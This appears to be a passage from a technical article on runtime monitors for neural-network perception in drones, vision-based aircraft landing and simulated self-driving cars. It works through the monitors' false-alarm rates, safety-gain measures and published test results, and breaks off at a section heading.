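The monitor checks height, speed and camera angle with rules in RTLola, a language for evaluating streams of sensor readings. Torens, Gupta and colleagues generate such rules automatically from a list of limits and test them on recorded HorizonUAM flights (*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*). In their example, the monitor raises an alarm when the drone is below 200 or above 230 metres above sea level, and a warning when it is below 205 or above 225 metres. If the ground is at 180 metres, the alarm heights match the network's limits of 20 and 50 metres above the ground. A drone climbing at 2 metres per second triggers the warning 2.5 seconds before the alarm.

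An engineer still has to match each limit to the right sensor reading by hand. The drone's log gives height in millimetres, so a rule that compared the raw number with 230 would raise constant alarms, which are easy to notice. Errors from uneven ground are less obvious. Where the ground rises to 195 metres, a drone at an altitude of 210 metres passes the rule but is only 15 metres above the ground. To avoid this, the monitor for the flight tests looks up the ground's elevation on a terrain map and subtracts it from the drone's altitude.

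A geofence, a virtual boundary around a permitted area, keeps the drone over the airfield, where the camera images have a fairly uniform background, and away from the trees, streets, cars and houses beyond it. DLR also monitored a narrow corridor around the planned route and set a timer for each waypoint. In the published flight, the drone stayed inside the corridor until the route ended, but it reached the fourth waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one to reset the timer. The resulting alarms indicate problems with the drone's progress, but not whether the network is finding people.

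A monitor can apply a rule only if something measures the quantities in it. If an engineer defines light rain by droplet size and rainfall rate, for example, both must be measured. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that if a sensor is missing or fails, nobody can establish whether the network is inside its ODD, so the network is unsafe to use. HorizonUAM's conditions for the aircraft included daylight and good weather, but none of the flight rules checked for them. The camera images provide some evidence of both.

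### Reducing an image to four numbers

After interviewing experts on machine perception, DLR chose four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Property | Calculation | Problem it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | average grey level, divided by 255 | underexposure or overexposure |
| Saturation | average strength of colour, divided by 255 | haze |
| Entropy | how widely the grey levels are spread, divided by the maximum | low contrast |
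| Edges | share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours | blur |

The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) × log₂ *p*(*i*),

where *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*. With 256 levels, the maximum is 8. A uniformly grey image scores 0, and one that is half light grey and half dark grey scores 1/8, or 0.125. To find edges, the program applies a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with those around it, and counts the pixels where the result is at least 25.

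Fixed limits on these numbers can remove very dark or very blurred images. To detect images that are merely unlike the training data, DLR calculates the four properties for every training image and fits a beta distribution to each. This is a curve between 0 and 1 that can be symmetrical or lean to one side. The monitor then rejects extreme values that are rare in the training data.

### How many good images the check rejects

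Suppose each of the four properties has limits that cut off 1 per cent of good images, and the monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. The total depends on how often the extremes coincide:

| Relation between the four properties | Good images rejected | False alarms per minute at 15 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correlated: the same images are extreme in all four | 1% | 9 |
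| Independent | 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.94% | 35 |
| No image is extreme in more than one | 4% | 36 |

Real properties probably lie between the first two cases, since a detailed scene tends to have both high entropy and many edges. Adding properties makes the problem worse. With twenty independent properties, the monitor would reject 18 per cent of good images. With four, engineers could keep the total at 1 per cent by setting the limits for each property to reject only 0.25 per cent of good images, but these wider limits would also let more bad images through.

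The calculation holds only while new images follow the same distribution as the training images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of check, with 1 per cent cuts, to images of runways absent from the training data, and 15 per cent of all images set off false alarms.

Torens and colleagues also combine the properties in a single number, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for their correlation. For two properties, with *z*₁ and *z*₂ as their distances from the mean in standard deviations and *ρ* as their correlation, it is

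*D* = √[(*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)].

Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.8. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in both has a distance of 1.6. If its entropy is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean but its edges are 1.5 below, the distance is 4.7. Blur can cause this because it removes sharp transitions but may leave a wide range of greys. If both properties follow bell curves, a distance limit of 3.0 rejects 1 per cent of good images. It also rejects the second image, which would pass separate 1 per cent limits on entropy and edges. Engineers can also set the total rate of false alarms directly, however many properties they combine.

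### The flight tests

In October 2022, DLR made twelve flights with a six-rotor drone at its test centre near Cochstedt and recorded 6,993 images. Mannequins stood in for people, so the drone never had to fly over anyone. On six of the flights, DLR deliberately operated outside the network's limits by flying the drone too high, too low or too fast, or with its camera at a 45-degree tilt.

The researchers picked 587 images at random and marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand. Across all the images, the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its reports were correct. When the researchers kept only the images taken inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87 and 96 per cent. The ODD's limits therefore separated conditions in which the network worked fairly well from those in which it often failed.

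The size of the improvement depends partly on the choice of flights. An operator who rarely left the ODD would gain much less from the rules. Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct results the rules discarded, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Inside the ODD, the network failed to find 13 per cent of the mannequins, and the rules on flight conditions could not detect these errors. Some may have been harmless, because a box that didn't match the hand-drawn one closely enough counted as a miss but would still have stopped a landing.

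Torens and colleagues suggest that a drone could hover for a few seconds and examine the same scene repeatedly. If errors were independent, three images would reduce a 13 per cent chance of overlooking someone to 0.2 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice because successive images tend to share the same problem.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same as on the other flights, but the edge score fell. It was at most 0.01 for every taped image and at least 0.1 for every other image, so any limit between these values would have caught every taped image without a false alarm. This is a clear result for one severe fault, but a monitor with only the other three properties would probably have detected nothing. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved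 Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) has since presented a process for choosing which properties to monitor.

### After an alarm

During the tests, the monitor had no connection to the autopilot, so an alarm had no effect on the drone's flight. A program called the safety switch combined the results of both checks and marked each image as trustworthy or not. An operator on the ground saw the marked images as live video, while a second operator supervised the flight from a separate station.

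In the design for an air taxi, an alarm would disable the automatic landing and hand control to a human pilot, who could land elsewhere or wait and look again. The pilot always sees the camera image and can search it for people. This fallback is weak when the camera is the problem, because the pilot sees the same blurred image.

The pilot would also see a warning light and a count of the images rejected over the past 30 seconds. At 15 images a second, the count would cover 450 images, and by the calculation above, the image check alone would wrongly reject between 4 and 18 of them in normal conditions. Pilots would need to know what count is normal. Torens and colleagues leave open whether the network may resume work after an alarm. If a single rejected image shut it down permanently, a false-alarm rate of 3.94 per cent would stop it after about 25 images on average, or less than two seconds,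 assuming that successive images were independent. The shutdown would therefore need to wait until rejections had persisted for a set time or their count had passed a limit.

The network and its monitor ran on the same computer during the tests, so one crash could have stopped both. Independent hardware was outside the tests' scope. Work with the air-taxi company Volocopter also began by leaving the response to a human. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a test flight in which an RTLola monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station, and treats automatic responses as a later step.

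### Conditions nobody wrote down

A rule covers only the conditions its author thought of. Engineers can list limits on single conditions fairly easily, but combinations are harder. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 1 centimetre during an exposure of a thousandth of a second. At dusk the camera might need a fiftieth of a second, and the drone would then move 20 centimetres, nearly half the width of a person seen from above. Both cases are within the speed limit, and no rule limits speed and exposure together.

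Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider such connections almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather. They derive the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition gives a new condition *x* a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The scores combine as

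*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁) × (1 − *α*₂) × … × (1 − *αₙ*),

and *x* belongs to the ODD if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold. Two nearby records with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.7. This method can exclude a combination that nobody recorded even if each value is ordinary, but engineers still have to choose what to record. If the data don't include exposure time, the resulting ODD cannot limit it.

Torfah and Seshia, in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, likewise learn a monitor from observations. Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI*, extract human-readable if-then rules that relate image properties to a detector's successes and failures. Filtering images with these rules improved the detector's results. Like the limits of Renault's weld monitor, the rules are specific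 to one network.

### Ordinary numbers, unfamiliar scenes

Dario and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which an image's appearance changes, for example through fog, from semantic shift, in which its content changes. DLR's four image statistics can detect covariate shift but contain almost no information about content. Randomly rearranging an image's pixels would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy, and turning the image upside down would not change any of the four statistics.

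The people the network looks for are also too small to change the averages much. A 1,280 by 960 image has about 1.2 million pixels, and a person might cover 800 of them. Making all 800 pixels 100 grey levels darker would lower the brightness by less than 0.0003. Someone under an umbrella or lying beneath a blanket could look unlike anyone in the training images without bringing any of the four numbers close to its limit.

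Detecting unfamiliar content requires a program that can interpret it, usually another neural network. For self-driving cars, Keser and colleagues use a large pretrained image model to compare camera images with the training data and detect both fog and unfamiliar objects such as animals. Other researchers train a network to reconstruct familiar images and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. Both methods add a second network that engineers cannot fully verify, whereas they can check DLR's four calculations line by line.

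Even a monitor for a single weather condition may need retraining when it is used on another vehicle. In *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive*, Jünger, Torens and colleagues (2025) adapted a fog detector for drones to cars and had to retrain it on simulated road scenes.

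## Runway detection during landing

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for landing aircraft on the same runway images: one that checks the flight conditions, one that uses the four image statistics DLR chose for its drone, and one that reads the network's last layer. Every image came with the runway's true position, so the researchers could count how many of the rejected images the network had got wrong.

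In a vision-based landing system, a neural network finds the runway in a camera image, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Small errors matter at long range, where the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), errors of more than two pixels may shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the direction of flight.

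### The images and the detector

The images come from the LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) dataset. Its 12,212 training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues defined an operational design domain in which the aircraft approaches a marked, fully visible runway in clear daylight, inside a "landing cone". The cone runs from 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) to 0.08 nautical miles (150 metres) before the runway. The aircraft must be on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. At the far end, it can be about 210 to 370 metres high and up to 390 metres off to either side. The domain also limits roll, pitch and yaw.

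The researchers kept the 7,868 training images (64 per cent) that lay inside the cone and discarded the rest. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for tuning. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with exactly one runway to find in each. Some of these images lie outside the cone.

The network is YOLOv5-n, a small relative of the detector on DLR's drone. It draws a rectangle around each runway it finds. A rectangle counts as correct if

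(area shared with the true rectangle) / (area covered by the two together) ≥ 0.7.

The threshold of 0.7 is stricter than the usual 0.5. However, if both rectangles are 40 pixels wide and equally tall, the network's rectangle can be 7 pixels too far left and still pass, since 33/47 is just over 0.7. A detection can therefore count as correct here but be too inaccurate for calculating a position.

The network counts as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or reports one where there is none. It was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images, or about 447.

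### Three monitors in series

The first monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone. It uses only flight data, which a real aircraft could get from GPS and inertial sensors. LARD doesn't record the weather, so the monitor cannot check for clear conditions. The second monitor is DLR's check on the four image statistics, with new limits taken from the runway training images. Both are black-box monitors and can reject an image before the network processes it.

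The third monitor looks inside the network, so it is not a black-box monitor. It adapts the method of Henzinger and colleagues, who draw boxes around a classifier's recorded activations. For each runway the network reports, the monitor checks whether the values in the last layer before the output fall inside a box. The researchers built the boxes from that layer's values on the training images, using only correct detections.

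Leaving out the wrong detections keeps the boxes small. Suppose a neuron has values between 1.0 and 2.5 for every correct detection and 6.0 for one wrong detection. A box that included all of them would extend to 6.0, so the monitor would also accept values between 2.5 and 6.0 for that neuron. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of leaving out wrong predictions on image classifiers. This raised the average share of errors that the box monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 68 per cent.

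Each monitor checks only the images that the previous one accepted, and it discards any image for which it raises an alarm. The experiment had no aircraft and no fallback, so it measured only which images the monitors discarded.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that suit any monitor. They give each prediction a safety score *S*, which reflects the hazards that follow from it, and a mission score *M*, which reflects the system's progress with its task. On average over the test inputs,

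safety gain = *S*(network with monitor) − *S*(network alone)

residual hazard = *S*(perfect network) − *S*(network with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(network alone) − *M*(network with monitor).

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures for a monitor in a car. Dario and colleagues simplify them by treating each image separately and every error as equally dangerous. Let *eᵢ* be 1 if the network is wrong on image *i* and 0 if it is right, and let *rᵢ* be 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. For *n* images,

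SG = (1/*n*) × Σ *eᵢrᵢ*

RH = (1/*n*) × Σ *eᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)

AC = (1/*n*) × Σ (1 − *eᵢ*)*rᵢ*.

Safety gain (SG) is the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard (RH) is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost (AC) is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. SG and RH therefore add up to the network's error rate, and SG and AC add up to the share of images rejected. Dividing SG by the share rejected gives the proportion of rejected images that the network got wrong. For a monitor that rejected images at random, this proportion would be about 20 per cent, the network's error rate.

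### Results on ordinary images

The last three columns follow from the published values of SG, RH and AC:

| Monitors (Dario and colleagues) | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | Errors among rejected | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Flight conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
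| Last layer | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Flight conditions + image statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 21% | 19.5% |
| Flight conditions + last layer | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. They also reject images that the network got right, which make up 31.1 per cent of all images. Most of the reduction comes from discarding so many images, since rejecting the same share (40.8 per cent) at random would have lowered the hazard to 0.120.

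The two black-box monitors did only slightly better than random rejection. The check on flight conditions rejected about 450 images, including 102 errors, while a random choice of the same size would have included about 92. The check on image statistics caught 91 errors, compared with 85 expected by chance. Random choices of this size typically vary by seven or eight errors either way, so neither result is clearly better than chance. The monitor that reads the last layer caught 88 errors, compared with 47 expected by chance, a difference far too large to be luck.

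With both black-box monitors in use, the system discards more than a third of its images, but the error rate on the rest falls only from 20.2 to 19.5 per cent. Adding the image statistics to the other two monitors makes the system discard a further 13.1 per cent of all images. The error rate among these additional discards is 17.6 per cent, the same as among all the images that the other two monitors had accepted.

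Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because their individual gains nearly add up when they are combined. This is weak evidence that each monitor detects a different kind of error. The combined gain, 0.097, is 76 per cent of the sum of the individual gains. Three unrelated random filters with the same rejection rates would retain about 85 per cent of their summed gains, because they would seldom reject the same images.

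The cone is a poor guide to errors because a runway looks much the same from just inside its edge, at 3.9 degrees to one side, as from just outside, at 4.1. DLR's rules on flight conditions separated good results from bad ones much better, but DLR had deliberately flown its drone well outside the limits. Ordinary terrain around a new runway may already look extreme in the image statistics, because the training images show only 22 runways.

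### Errors that leave nothing to inspect

The third monitor, the box monitor, has no values to check when the network reports no runway. The network found 78.1 per cent of the runways and missed 484. Of the rectangles it drew, 86.9 per cent were correct and about 260 were wrong. Even if each wrong rectangle belonged to a different missed runway, the network would have reported no runway in at least 224 images. The box monitor caught only 88 errors in total, so it accepted most of these images. (The 484 misses exceed the 447 errors that follow from the published hazard. Dario and colleagues don't explain the difference, so this calculation is approximate.)

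A much simpler black-box check would have caught all of these errors. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so any output without exactly one rectangle must be wrong. Rejecting such outputs would give a safety gain of at least 0.10, slightly more than the three monitors achieve together, with zero availability cost. In flight, the check would also need a position fix to establish that exactly one runway should be in view.

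These errors are probably less dangerous, however, because when the network reports nothing, the landing system cannot calculate a position and can alert the crew, but a misplaced rectangle produces a wrong position that looks valid. The experiment counts both errors as equally hazardous, so its figures don't show how many of the more dangerous ones each monitor caught.

### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered all 2,212 test images with brightening, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The flight data stayed the same, so the check on flight conditions could not respond, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results, with the shares of errors again calculated from SG and AC:

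| Images (Dario and colleagues) | Network wrong | Image statistics: rejected | Errors among these | Last layer: rejected | Errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 21% | 11% | 38% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 40% | 22% | 13% | 40% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 31% | 17% | 36% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 42% | 21% | 45% |
| Mild noise | 32% | nearly 100% | 32% | 15% | 25% |
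| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 82% | 13% | 36% |

Under strong noise, the monitor based on image statistics removes all the hazard by rejecting every image, which is sensible because the network is wrong on four out of five of them. It also rejects almost every image under mild noise, although the network is still right on 68 per cent of those. The monitor detects noise reliably, but it does not measure how much noise the network can tolerate.

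Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubles the network's error rate, yet the image statistics reject 19 per cent of the images, the same share as without blur. The rejected images also contain fewer errors than random rejection would give, about 133 instead of 166. The edge score detected a taped lens on DLR's drone without error, but frosted blur scrambles neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them, which may preserve enough sharp differences to keep the score normal. The monitor would then still reject images for unusual terrain or light, and the runway may happen to stand out well in those images.

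The monitor on the last layer does much worse than chance under noise. Under strong noise, the network is wrong on 82 per cent of all images but on only 36 per cent of those the monitor rejects. This is probably because noise often makes the network report no runway, which leaves this monitor nothing to check. Dario and colleagues recommend first using the image statistics to filter out corrupted images, then using the last layer for finer decisions on the rest.

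### Unfamiliar input and network error

Four years before the runway experiment, Guérin, who also took part in it, had argued that unfamiliarity is a poor stand-in for error. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a network *f* is correct its scope:

*D_f* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) },

where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor would reject exactly these inputs. The set changes with the network, because two networks trained on the same images make different mistakes. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the training data.

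An out-of-distribution monitor raises a false alarm when the network generalises correctly to an unfamiliar image, and it misses the error when the network fails on a familiar one. Networks can fail even on images they were trained on, and one network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

Guérin and colleagues also object that there is no exact point at which an image becomes out-of-distribution (OOD). They brightened a set of photographs step by step. By the second step, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13 per cent, but it still classified more than 80 per cent of the images correctly. People can disagree about whether those images are OOD, but anyone with the true labels can check which ones the network got wrong.

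To measure the difference, the researchers paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. They used two networks with each of the 27 pairings, which gave 54 test cases. Some of the unfamiliar sets showed new kinds of object, some were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and others contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. The researchers simulated a perfect OOD monitor by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one.

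Even this ideal monitor missed more than 7 per cent of errors in half of the tests with new kinds of object, and it missed more in the tests with altered images and attacks. It raised no false alarms on new kinds of object, because the network has no category for them and so every answer it gives is wrong. But it rejected many correct answers on the altered images.

The mix of images in such tests makes an OOD monitor look more effective than it is. Suppose a network is wrong on 7 per cent of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 images of new objects. A perfect OOD monitor catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93 per cent. If only 100 images show new objects, it catches 100 of 800, or 12.5 per cent. An aircraft that mostly flies in familiar conditions is closer to the second case.

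The choice of target also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, all of which read a network's inner activations or its raw output scores. The box monitor clearly caught the most network errors, but it had no such lead at finding unfamiliar images. They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch and should include unfamiliar images in the test. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts this approach because it avoids ambiguity about what counts as unfamiliar.

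In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) described detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as related problems, and used the network's highest confidence score for both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise that approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept that finding unfamiliar inputs can be worthwhile, but argue that a network's confidence and inner features are the wrong tools for it.

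Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns only the features it needs for its own task. They trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs produced nearly the same inner features as the cats. A detector based on those features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports using separate calculations on the image, like DLR's, to find unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that those calculations are good at finding errors.

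The term "out-of-model-scope" has since gained a second meaning. Valentin and colleagues use it for images in which a landing network has not found the features it relies on, such as runway edges and markings. Their monitor looks inside the network and distinguishes images with a runway from images without one, scoring 0.96 on the same scale. It could detect when a network reports a runway that isn't there, but finding the right features does not guarantee an accurate position.

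### Whether to reject unfamiliar images anyway

Dario and colleagues defend the rejection of unfamiliar images as a precaution. Engineers have tested a network only under certain conditions, and a correct answer outside those conditions may be luck. They therefore think a monitor should reject an image from outside the landing cone even if the network is right, and that this rejection should not count as a false alarm. They also accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images, because corruption is rare.

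Needlessly rejecting corrupted images matters little if such images are rare. If one image in 100 had mild noise, rejecting every noisy image would needlessly discard less than 0.7 per cent of all images. But the monitor based on image statistics also wrongly rejects 15 per cent of all images in the unaltered test set. These are clean pictures of runways that the network had not seen in training, and any aircraft with such a system would encounter them regularly.

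The precaution also depends on the network being reliable in familiar conditions. This network was wrong on 19.6 per cent of the images inside the landing cone, nearly as often as on those outside it. A better detector might fail mainly on unfamiliar images, in which case the same two monitors would catch a much larger share of its errors. The results are therefore better evidence about this combination of network and limits than about black-box monitors in general. Dario and colleagues judge that availability with the monitors is too low for a safety-critical system.

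### From single images to a whole approach

The system takes many images during a landing, so the effect of a false alarm depends on what the aircraft does next. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft needs about 77 seconds to fly through the landing cone. If the monitors rejected only occasional images, the system could wait for the next one. If they rejected nearly every image of a runway because of the terrain around it, the aircraft could not use the system there. The published figures are averages over 79 runways, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart.

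*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, stresses the need to evaluate a monitor within the system it protects. The paper that introduced the three measures shows how much this can matter. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a black-box monitor that checked image contrast and the consistency of detections. They ran a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 53 times, with different image faults.

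The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors on individual images, with a false alarm on only about one image in 15 (a rate of 0.065). Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents but cut driving time by 80 per cent, because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run and each run lasted 220 images.

False alarms can also reduce safety directly. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested monitors for a drone that must choose a place to land in a city. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone opens a parachute and lands wherever it is. In a test with one type of image fault, a stricter monitor caught 81 per cent of the unsafe landing places, compared with 70 per cent for a less strict one. But it also rejected 25 per cent of the safe places, compared with 14 per cent, and its safety gain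 was lower, at 0.053 compared with 0.134. An aircraft on approach usually has a better alternative, because it can climb away and try again, but it has less opportunity to do so as its fuel runs low.

### Checking the runway's shape

A black-box monitor can do more with the network's output than count rectangles. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use a network that reports the four corners of the runway, each with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The true dimensions of the runway are on record, so only certain arrangements of corners are possible from any viewpoint. The monitor finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the reported corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and measures the differences. It adds them up as

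*q* = Σ (*rⱼ* / *σⱼ*)²,

where *rⱼ* is the difference in one coordinate, after a correction for the fitting, and *σⱼ* is the network's stated uncertainty. If *q* is too large, the monitor rejects the result. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar method to detect a faulty satellite signal.

The four corners of the runway give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for detecting errors. If the stated uncertainties are accurate, a limit of 9.2 on *q* gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

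In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position was consistent with both that end and the correctly placed near end, so *q* was large. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation images, the values of *q* were clearly separate from the normal ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one large, artificial error. Unlike the image statistics, this check tests the network's answer, so it can accept a correct answer on an unfamiliar image.

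The method depends on the network estimating its uncertainty accurately. Estimates that are too low cause more false alarms, and estimates that are too high cause missed errors. Errors that move all the corners together are harder to detect, because the corners may still form a possible view of the runway. For example, if the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners fit perfectly and the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the two runways. A comparison with GPS would reveal this error, since parallel runways are often hundreds of metres apart.

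## Predicting failures of a self-driving car from its camera images

A monitor can check a landing network's answer against the known dimensions of the runway, but a network that steers a car may output only a steering angle, and nobody knows the correct angle for every moment on the road. A single wrong angle may also be harmless. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella, 2019) therefore presents SelfOracle, a monitor that uses only the camera images to predict whether the car is about to crash or leave the road.

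### Redrawing the road

DLR chose four image statistics by hand for its drone. SelfOracle instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from that list. In the version that later studies used, the list has only two numbers, far too few to hold every detail. The autoencoder therefore has to rely on what its training images have in common, such as the usual layout of road and sky, so it reconstructs familiar scenes fairly well and unfamiliar ones badly.

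The researchers collected 124,638 images by manually driving ten laps on each of three simulated tracks in normal conditions. They trained both the driving networks and the autoencoder on these images. The autoencoder has no other link to the driving networks, so SelfOracle is a black-box monitor. The design assumes that the driving network may mishandle scenes the autoencoder cannot redraw.

The reconstruction error measures the difference between an image *x* and its redrawn version *x*′:

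*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1 / *WHC*) × Σ (*x* − *x*′)²

The sum covers every pixel in each colour channel, where *W* and *H* are the image's width and height in pixels and *C* is the number of channels, usually three.

### From an accepted false-alarm rate to a threshold

Reconstruction errors vary even in normal driving. The researchers fit them with a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long tail towards high values. Its mean is its shape *α* divided by its rate *β*. In their example, *α* is 15 and *β* is 392, so the mean error is 0.038.

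An engineer then chooses *ε*, the share of normal images that may exceed the threshold. If *F* is the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of errors up to a given value, the threshold is

*θ* = *F*⁻¹(1 − *ε*).

For the example distribution, this gives:

| Accepted false-alarm rate *ε* | Threshold *θ* |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

An image with an error of 0.060 raises an alarm at the 5 per cent setting but not at the 1 per cent setting. This method requires no examples of failures, which is useful because engineers cannot list every condition that might cause a failure.

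### Why the monitor averages over time

The camera takes about ten images a second. If the monitor judged each image separately, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. Even the 1 per cent setting would produce 360 an hour.

SelfOracle therefore compares the threshold with the average error of the last few images. Suppose it averages five images with errors of 0.036, 0.041, 0.070, 0.038 and 0.040. The third error exceeds the 5 and 1 per cent thresholds, but the average is 0.045, so there is no alarm. If heavy rain starts and raises the error of each new image from 0.038 to 0.070, the average passes the 5 per cent threshold after three rainy images and the 1 per cent threshold after five. Like a persistence time, averaging filters out isolated outliers but delays the alarm.

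The researchers judged periods of 30 images, or about three seconds. If errors in successive images were independent, averages over 30 images would almost never reach the 5 per cent threshold, which would lie nearly ten standard deviations above their mean. But 4.6 per cent of the periods in normal driving set off a false alarm. Neighbouring images evidently tend to have similar errors, probably because some stretches of track are harder to redraw than others. Averaging still reduced false alarms from one every two seconds to about one a minute, but that is too many for a car on a public road.

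### Results in the simulator

The tests used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity and three networks that steer from camera images: NVIDIA's DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. All three could drive several laps in normal conditions without a failure. The researchers then added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, or combined that cycle with one kind of weather. The effects grew stronger and weaker over periods of 60 seconds. Including normal driving, each network drove two laps in eight conditions on each of three tracks, for a total of 72 runs.

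An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. At the simulator's top speed of 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 54 metres in four seconds. It could stop within about 22 metres if it began braking after a half-second delay and slowed at 6 metres per second squared.

The best-performing type of autoencoder gave these results:

| Setting (Stocco and Calzana) | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Share of alarms that were false, changed conditions |
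|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 72% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 68% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but its results show that the two figures come from different settings. At the 1 per cent setting, the monitor would miss 44 per cent of the failures and raise a false alarm about every 25 minutes in normal driving.

Stocco and Calzana also report that predictions remained fairly good six seconds before a failure. They advise caution about this result because they had made the conditions worsen gradually, so rain heavy enough to push a car off the road was usually already heavy six seconds earlier. The monitor may therefore have detected the bad weather early without predicting the particular failure.

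Another version of SelfOracle predicted each image from the preceding ones. Its prediction error distinguished the periods before failures from normal driving almost as well as the best version's did, scoring 0.915 compared with 0.924 (chance is 0.5). But at the 5 per cent setting its threshold was too high, and it predicted only 10 per cent of the failures. It raised no false alarms in normal driving, so comparing the versions on false alarms alone would have favoured it.

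The researchers ran the monitor on recorded images, so its alarms could not slow the car or change its course, and the experiment could not measure how many accidents the monitor would have prevented. They left the car's response to an alarm to later work.

### Faulty networks on a sunny day

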